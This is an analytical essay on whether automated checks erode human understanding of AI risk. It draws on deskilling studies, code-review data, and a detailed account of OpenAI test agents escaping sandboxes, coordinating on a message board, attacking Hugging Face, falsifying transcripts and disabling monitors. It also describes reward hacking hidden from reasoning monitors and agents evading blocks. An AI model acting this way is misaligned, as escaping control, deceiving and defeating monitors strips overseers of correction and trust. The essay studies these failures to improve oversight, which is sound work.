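Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least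 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without the software, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025),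 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

The results with the software also complicate the explanation. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the software should have made up for some or all of the loss. The rates with and without the software could both have been lower because patients or workload changed, or because doctors searched less carefully even when the software was on.

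A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before.

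However, the trial can't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Even a temporary loss would concern the bank, because its monitor runs every day, so its reviewers would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

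Training with AI may benefit newcomers. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't show how large or lasting the harm is.

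### Who still reads the code

Programmers usually learn about each other's code by reviewing it. One person proposes a change, and another reads it and may comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations to test whether staff understand their work. It also measures how code reviews have changed in open-source AI projects, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The data cover 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations.

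By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs. But people still reviewed nearly 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, about the same share as before.

Dividing the paper's totals gives two more figures, which help to explain this:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
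|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter between 2024 and 2026. Most of the decline in comments per thousand lines came from changes getting longer, which left reviewers with many more lines to understand in each change.

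Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less. Some of the extra lines may be in generated files that nobody needs to read, and AI reviewers may now catch small faults that people used to mention. A steady review rate doesn't prove understanding either, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it closely. The "no AI detected" group also contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, since the researchers could only find AI use that left a trace.

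Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, usually with automation tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But the June 2026 figure was 44% in the repositories that were active throughout, so much of the fall came from projects joining the data. When nobody reviews a change and its submitter didn't read it, there may be nobody who knows what it does.

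These are public projects, and the leading AI companies' code may be different. Bodkin and colleagues quote some of their staff. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models carry out, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that staff now had to ask one copy of a model to read another's output, and thought people had still been reading the code "1-1.5 generations ago". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

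These remarks come from only three people, so we can't infer from them how many of their colleagues would agree. Someone who rarely reads code may still understand a system well through its design and test results. But the Anthropic employee describes losing track of their own work, which can happen even to a skilled programmer.

### Do people adapt?

People have given up skills to machines before without much harm. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let accountants spend less time on calculations and more on bookkeeping and tax strategy. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that AI agents will be similar, with real but modest effects on people's thinking that will shrink as people learn when to trust an agent, as they did with search engines and autocomplete.

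Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect that overseeing agents is harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

Some users also report losing focus and skill, and one study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This evidence is weaker because users may misjudge their own abilities, and brain activity while writing one essay doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

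Finally, they reply that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They cite research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had done. An overseer who had learned to spot an older model's mistakes might then face new ones. The objection depends on the tool staying the same long enough for people to get used to it, but the bank's supplier may replace the model several times a year.

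Some skills are also safer to lose than others. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when AI can supply it. An engineer at the bank could forget how to write a rule in Cedar, but someone must be able to tell that "less than 500" and "$500 or less" are different limits.

Even people who adapt well need to find out what has changed. A fraud analyst may become expert at supervising agents and still not know that a particular agent accepts screenshots.

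### What this means for risk and compliance staff

The endoscopy results are the hardest to apply to risk and compliance staff. Finding an adenoma is a visual skill that doctors practise on patient after patient, and laboratory tests later confirm what they removed. A compliance officer might judge whether a risk assessment is adequate a few times a month and never learn whether the judgement was right. Such a skill could fade faster for lack of practice, or more slowly because it depends on general knowledge, and a bank can't tell which to expect from the Polish figure of six percentage points.

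The experiment with developers is a closer comparison, because it was about how people learn something new. A junior risk analyst who writes an assessment of the refund agent has to find out what tools it uses and how it could fail. If software drafts the assessment and the analyst only approves it, the analyst could fail to learn these things, as happened to the developers who had AI write all their code. But a wrong risk assessment doesn't produce error messages, so the analyst might learn less than a programmer even when working by hand.

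Overseers who came from the refunds team could become worse at judging refunds. Those who came from legal or IT may never have judged one, so the bank would have to teach them, perhaps by having them work through old cases without the agent's answers.

Knowledge of the current system depends less on the profession. The open-source figures don't measure how much a bank's staff know, but the bank faces the same difficulty when its systems change faster than people can read about the changes. A compliance officer with 30 years' experience will not know about the screenshots unless someone reads the new code, tests the agent or notices the bad refunds.

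## The alerts before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

People can also notice a problem without seeing how serious it is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking the limits of their environment more than six weeks earlier, and a security tool had alerted them again two weeks before the attack.

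On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the public account of what staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### What staff and monitors noticed

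OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet and from each other. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service for installing software.

The trouble began earlier, while OpenAI was training new models. On 12 May an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the software service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

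On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which software tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' heavy use of the service crashed it on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and brought a rebuilt version online. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

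Agents were back on the internet within about a day and soon set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about unusual account activity in the software service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with an attack on its own systems, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating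 the same incident.

### Where awareness stopped

Endsley's three levels of situational awareness help to locate the gap on each date:

| Date | What staff perceived | What they understood | What they foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and the internet without permission | Unknown | Unknown |
| 27 June | A sweep of the internal network | It came from a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages | Probably no serious harm, since they let the test continue |
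| 5–6 July | A crashed service with an unauthorised administrator | A security flaw had exposed the service | Further use of that flaw, which they blocked |
| 17 July | An attack on Hugging Face | Not that OpenAI's agents had carried it out | Possible harm to OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | Unusual account activity | Agents in a test had caused it, and had probably attacked Hugging Face | Further harm, so they stopped the tests |

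The last column is mostly an inference from what people did, because OpenAI has not published what they expected.

The responders on 27 June had identified which test the sweep came from and how the agents were communicating. They seem to have misjudged what agents that could share discoveries would do next. The sweep might also have looked innocent to them, because ExploitGym requires agents to attack software and scanning a network could be part of that work. The security analysts in Alahmadi's study would have called such an alert a benign trigger. OpenAI does not say whether its staff reasoned this way.

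On 5 July the gap was in the responders' understanding of the problem. They dealt with a flaw in the software, and rebuilding the service also erased the message board. But some of the agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during training. Someone who saw the problem as a software flaw would expect the repair to solve it, even though agents had been looking for ways out since May and could be expected to look for another.

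At least two groups at OpenAI had learned about the message board by the end of June, but the leaders handling the July crash had not. The company was much like the bank whose engineer, fraud analyst and complaints team each hold one fact that the overseer needs.

### Complacency, fatigue or unclear responsibility?

Complacency may explain why nobody was watching these tests more closely. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, and staff who trusted it would have had less reason to check what the agents were doing. To call this complacency, we would need to know how much checking the staff did and how much they thought was necessary. The term poorly describes the response on 27 June, when people investigated the alert and found its source.

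Alert fatigue is another possible explanation. A tired responder may investigate an alert and then accept the first harmless explanation. But OpenAI has not published how many alerts its on-call staff received that month or how many were false, and without those figures there is no way to tell whether the decision resulted from fatigue or an ordinary misjudgment.

Another possible explanation is the normalisation of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA had seen damage to the seals on earlier shuttle flights and came to treat it as acceptable because those flights returned safely. OpenAI's agents likewise broke their limits in May and June without doing any obvious damage. OpenAI was also familiar with cheating by agents, which it describes as a long-standing problem in all current leading models.

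David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, made a related criticism of the company as a whole when he resigned in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that the company's reliance on trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". However, deviance usually becomes normal only when the same people see it repeatedly, and the leaders who handled the July crash had not heard about the message board.

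Unclear responsibility is the best-supported explanation, although the evidence is indirect. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It also says that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder who sees a port sweep may check whether an outsider has broken in, and close the case on learning that a company test caused it. The responder might then leave it to researchers to ask whether the agents should have been talking to each other. OpenAI's promise suggests that the old rules were not clear enough, but it doesn't prove that anyone on duty on 27 June was unsure who could stop the test.

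Skill loss looks unlikely as an explanation for that day, since the responders traced the sweep correctly.

### Would more monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI's own account supports the view that it had too little automation. The company already used AI monitors to read agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that the company didn't learn of the breach for a week.

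The claim about the later monitor is plausible, because the agents often described what they were doing in plain words. If the breach began when agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, early on 11 July, the page would have come at least five hours before an agent found the credentials that made the attack possible. However, OpenAI made the comparison after it had studied the incident and used what it learned to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. It has not published how often the system pages people over false alarms.

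An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, which was far more warning than the later monitor would have given them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June decision alongside the internal team's observation in May. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

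Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from tests that started on or after 7 July. If OpenAI had stopped the run, repaired the service and restarted, the later agents could still have found another way out. To prevent the attack, the company would have had to recognise that agents were working together to escape, and keep the tests stopped until it had dealt with that.

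OpenAI's new paging rule partly addresses this. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need good evidence that nothing was wrong to let it continue, so they could stop a dangerous run before they understood it.

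The rule still depends on what people count as a false positive. A responder could call the June alert a false positive because a hacking test had caused the sweep, or real because the agents had no permission to communicate. Someone who is paged several times a night may also become quick to find a harmless explanation. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

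Monitors also have weaknesses. During the July incident, agents obtained credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. In October, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that agents had switched off monitoring inside OpenAI.

Some employees may have seen the danger in advance but lacked the authority to act on it, and the EDPS counts such authority among its conditions for effective oversight. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, two employees warned executives about security months before the attack. The executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time.

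Commercial pressure explains the decision on 27 June less well than it explains why executives might accept a general risk. The on-call staff made that decision, and OpenAI does not say whether a release date influenced it. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

These explanations fit different periods. Up to 6 July, people had alerts and misjudged them. From 8 July to 19 July, OpenAI reports no alert that prompted anyone to look, so better monitoring would have made the most difference then. Neither period shows that automated checks had reduced what staff knew. On 27 June, the security tool gave responders a clue that they might not have found themselves.

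### Investigating with AI analysts

After the attack, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

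*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. At eight hours a novel, three people each working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 13 years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, summarised what they found and picked out passages for people to read. They wrote well over a thousand pages. METR calls them "often-unreliable", and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

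With their help, the investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that, contrary to a common assumption, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. No such scorer existed, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer.

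METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. But it believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

Some of these errors were simple. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search found this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed at least one agent that had done it.

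Results also depended on how the investigators framed the question. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. Someone who saw only one of these percentages would not know how much it depended on the definition.

The AI analysts also made errors of judgement. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which the investigators had review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". "The board" was the message board, so the approval had come from other agents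 taking part in the attack.

### When the summaries share a mistake

The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as their analyst, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that the analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying but could not rule it out, because the same model had knowingly joined in forbidden activity during the attack.

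A second AI analyst helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose transcripts contain 500 malicious acts and each of two analysts misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss about 4%, or 20 acts. If they miss exactly the same acts, together they will still miss 100, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

This could happen at the bank if its refund agent and monitor used the same model. The agent might accept a faked screenshot as proof of a duplicate charge, and the monitor might make the same mistake when it read the transcript. The overseer would then read in a summary that the customer had provided evidence.

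People can catch only some of these problems by checking the summaries. METR's investigators read passages themselves, but AI analysts had chosen most of them. The investigators could check whether the analysts had described those passages correctly, but they had to read other material to find what the analysts had overlooked. They did read some random passages, though these were a tiny part of the whole.

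They could check other things against independent records. AI analysts had estimated when each agent took each action. OpenAI supplied the true times for 20 of these actions, and the estimates for those 20 were within a few minutes.

The investigators also tested whether their data were complete by choosing random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Their first roughly 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, which a reader could not have learned from a summary of those transcripts. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, and an analyst traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them.

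Some of METR's findings therefore deserve more confidence than others. The number of agents on the message board comes largely from a text search of the transcripts, which the investigators tested for completeness. The finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from people depends on AI analysts noticing subtle reasoning, and METR warns that its searches could have missed stronger examples. The Next Web reports that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans but omits that warning. A manager who read only the news story would be relying on a journalist's summary of a report based on AI summaries, and could not tell how uncertain the finding was.

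## The argument that automated gates reduce understanding, and the objections

The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence that automated checks leave people less informed, because OpenAI had too few of them in place. The general argument for that conclusion doesn't depend on any one incident. It has four premises:

1. Overseeing more capable AI systems requires people who understand their risks.
2. People gain and keep that understanding largely by carrying out checks themselves.
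3. Automated gates take over those checks and give people little understanding in return.
4. People deal poorly with the exceptions that the gates leave to them.

If all four are true, and organisations automate more checks as their systems become more capable, overseers' awareness of risk will fall while their need for it grows.

Mitchell and colleagues make a closely related argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are mainly concerned with people who have to approve an AI agent's actions while using it. Automated gates spare people many of those approvals, so a bank could accept this argument and still want more gates. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

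### Do overseers need to understand the risks?

A defender of automated gates could argue that if the bank loses little money to bad refunds and treats its customers well, it doesn't matter whether the overseer can explain why. People who ride in lifts rarely know how the brakes work either. They rely on inspections and a long record of safe journeys.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out a model that suits this view. The expected loss from a decision is

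E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

where P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm when the level of automation is A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when there is harm.

Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, the gates let half of the wrong ones through, and each one that gets through costs the bank $80. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $80 = $0.80 per refund, or $9,600 a day on 12,000 refunds. This formula doesn't include what people understand, so better gates that let only a quarter of the wrong refunds through would save the bank $4,800 a day even if nobody there learned anything.

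However, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Srivastava and Sah apply their model to Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a configuration error in new software reactivated old code. They put the probability of failure at about 98%, but they calculated this from the loss itself, by assuming that the firm could have lost about $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm. No one can tell from a single large loss how likely it was. To estimate the risk beforehand, someone at the firm would have needed to know that the old code was still there and could start running again.

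Gates have a similar limit, because they test for failures someone has foreseen. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

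If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there would have been 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A gate that counted hacking words would have recorded a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the pressure caused the fall. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

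A defender of gates could answer that Google found the problem by measuring more things, and that it could now build a gate that compares a model's solutions with its reasoning. That is true, but someone first had to suspect that a model might stop mentioning hacks while still using them. An overseer who knew how the training worked would have had a reason to distrust the 61%, unlike one who saw only the result of the word count.

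The premise is less plausible if "understand" means knowing how a model works internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. But they also say that we don't understand how these networks work. If overseers needed that understanding, nobody could oversee today's AI systems. It is more realistic to require that overseers know what a system does, how it tends to fail and what each gate covers.

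Even the comparison with lifts supports a limited version of the premise. Passengers don't need to understand lifts, but the engineers who design the safety tests do. A lift also works much the same way from one inspection to the next, whereas the bank's supplier may replace its model several times a year. So the bank needs some people who understand the refund agent, though not everyone who works with it has to.

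Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better training will align AI systems so well with what people want that human oversight becomes unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. Training on these ratings could therefore produce systems that are harder to oversee. These are good reasons to keep human oversight now, but they don't prove that every later system will need as much.

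### What would people have read without the gates?

Some evidence supports the idea that people learn about a system by checking it themselves. The developers who wrote code without an AI assistant did better on the quiz afterwards, especially on questions about finding errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that automation gives people fewer occasions to look for evidence and consider other explanations. They add that experts rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise, for example when an experienced developer uses a coding agent in an unfamiliar programming language. A compliance officer who moves from checking loan decisions to checking AI agents could be in a similar position.

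But a gate can reduce understanding only if people would have learned more without it. If nobody was reading an agent's transcripts before, automating that review doesn't replace any human work.

A good example is OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which Shapiro (2026) describes in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. After an agent finishes a session, a language model reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, messages and tool results. Within 30 minutes, it decides whether the agent departed from what the user wanted or broke company rules, and how seriously. The system alerts OpenAI's safety and security staff to possible problems.

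In about five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported and others that people would probably have missed.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, reading each session for one minute would take about 333,000 hours, or 167 people working 2,000 hours each. OpenAI would never have done that, but the monitor gave its staff about seven serious-looking cases a day to examine.

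Staff who had read no transcripts before would have learned more about their agents from reading those cases. In one, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the block by splitting its commands into small steps that would each look harmless. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had unintentionally encouraged such workarounds. It changed the instructions after this and similar cases, and the behaviour became less common, though it didn't stop. In another, an agent that couldn't connect to the messaging service Slack took access keys from the computer's store of passwords.

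The record is less reassuring about problems nobody noticed. The monitor flagged every problem that staff reported, but how much that shows depends on the number of reports. A monitor that missed one case in ten would have a 35% chance of flagging all of ten reported cases, but only about a 0.5% chance of flagging all of 50. Employees also tend to report obvious problems, which are probably the easiest for a monitor to detect. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet say with confidence how many problems the monitor misses in real use.

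Staff may also see an unrepresentative set of cases. OpenAI describes agents deceiving users, hiding uncertainty and getting around restrictions as "common", meaning that each affects less than 1% of sessions. If one of these occurred in 0.1% of 20 million sessions, that would be 20,000 cases, twenty times the number that triggered moderate alerts. People who read only the alerts could learn little about the ordinary cases, even if they learned a lot about the more serious ones.

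It also matters who learns from the alerts. They go to specialist teams, so a security analyst may learn that agents take keys from password stores while the engineer who uses the agent every day does not. If that engineer used to read the agent's work and stops because the monitor now does, the security team will understand more about what the agent does, but the engineer will understand less.

Automation could both reduce and add to understanding at the bank. Staff lost their experience of ordinary requests when the refund agent took over. But nobody had compared all 20,000 daily requests for signs of coordinated fraud, so a monitor that does this could show the overseer patterns that no employee would have seen. Whether automation reduces understanding therefore depends partly on whether people were doing the work before.

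### What can people learn from a gate?

A gate that nearly always gives the same answer doesn't tell people much. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures how informative a result is by how unlikely it was. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. If 98% of the bank's release tests end in a pass, a pass carries about 0.03 bits and a failure about 5.6. The average is

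0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 5.6 ≈ 0.14 bits,

compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. This only measures how surprising the result is. The overseer who sees "fail" knows that something is wrong, but still has to read the failed conversations to find out what.

Failures can teach people a good deal when the results show how a model failed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's managers therefore knew both that the model had failed and how it had misbehaved.

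This is strong evidence that automated tests can improve people's understanding, but weaker evidence against the claim about gates, because people seem to have considered the results and made the decision. A gate in the strict sense would have stopped the release without requiring anyone to discuss it. If the engineers had then retrained the model until it passed, the managers might have seen only the pass. Google's training run also suggests that a model trained against a test could learn to avoid what the test measures without losing the bad behaviour.

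Some people think better tools would fix this. A gate could show its reasons, link to the relevant transcripts and keep a full record of the agent's actions, giving people the understanding they would have gained by checking. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that this wouldn't be enough, because people rarely study explanations in detail, and an explanation can be wrong or settle someone's opinion before they have looked at the evidence. Better tools also don't help a reviewer who has worked too long without a break or lacks the knowledge for the job.

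The first reason matters for the bank if its overseer reads a convincing explanation instead of the account records. But without an explanation, the overseer may see only a green mark, and an explanation that links to the records at least makes them easier to check. The objection therefore weakens any claim that gates must leave people ignorant, but there are still reasons to doubt that explanations alone would restore what people used to learn.

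Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could get worse over time. An attentive reviewer may question an agent's plan and refuse to approve it, while a tired one may approve it because it reads well. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, the training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then learn even less from what they read. The developer could cause this unintentionally by rewarding approval when it wants work that someone has checked properly.

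This feedback loop is plausible, and it resembles the well-known tendency of models trained on human ratings to flatter their users. But Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed agent. The danger is also greater where people approve each action than where a fixed rule does. A well-written refund request won't make the bank's payment rule more lenient, although it might have that effect on the monitor, which is itself a language model.

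### Would people handle exceptions better without gates?

Automated gates leave people with the cases that software can't settle, and people often do badly on such cases. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and Skitka's participants followed wrong instructions even though they had the correct information in front of them. But gates may not cause these errors, because people might be poor reviewers with or without them.

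*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes an interview that Amazon security engineer Eric Brandwine gave to The Register, a technology news site. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with hospital staff who rush to every alarm on their first day, find that the patients are fine, and eventually stop responding. He calls this the normalisation of deviance, as Vaughan did in her study of the Challenger disaster.

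Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. Amazon also limits what each agent may do, adds several layers of automated checks and keeps a complete record. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible for the outage even though he didn't approve each step.

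Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this position. It sells the computing services on which companies run AI agents, and customers can run far more agents if people don't have to approve every action. The argument fits the evidence on approval fatigue, and Amazon's interest is no reason to dismiss it. But Brandwine's remarks are a prediction, not a measurement of how quickly Amazon's reviewers get worse.

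Accountability also doesn't tell a person what their agent is doing. It may encourage them to find out, but the experiment that made pilots accountable for their performance found no significant effect. An engineer at the bank who has a complete log of 160,000 actions, and is blamed for any that go wrong, still needs a way to know which ones to check.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggested that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the presence of a person gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. According to Hembree, IBM has similarly warned that keeping a human in the loop when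 companies use AI amounts to "liability laundering".

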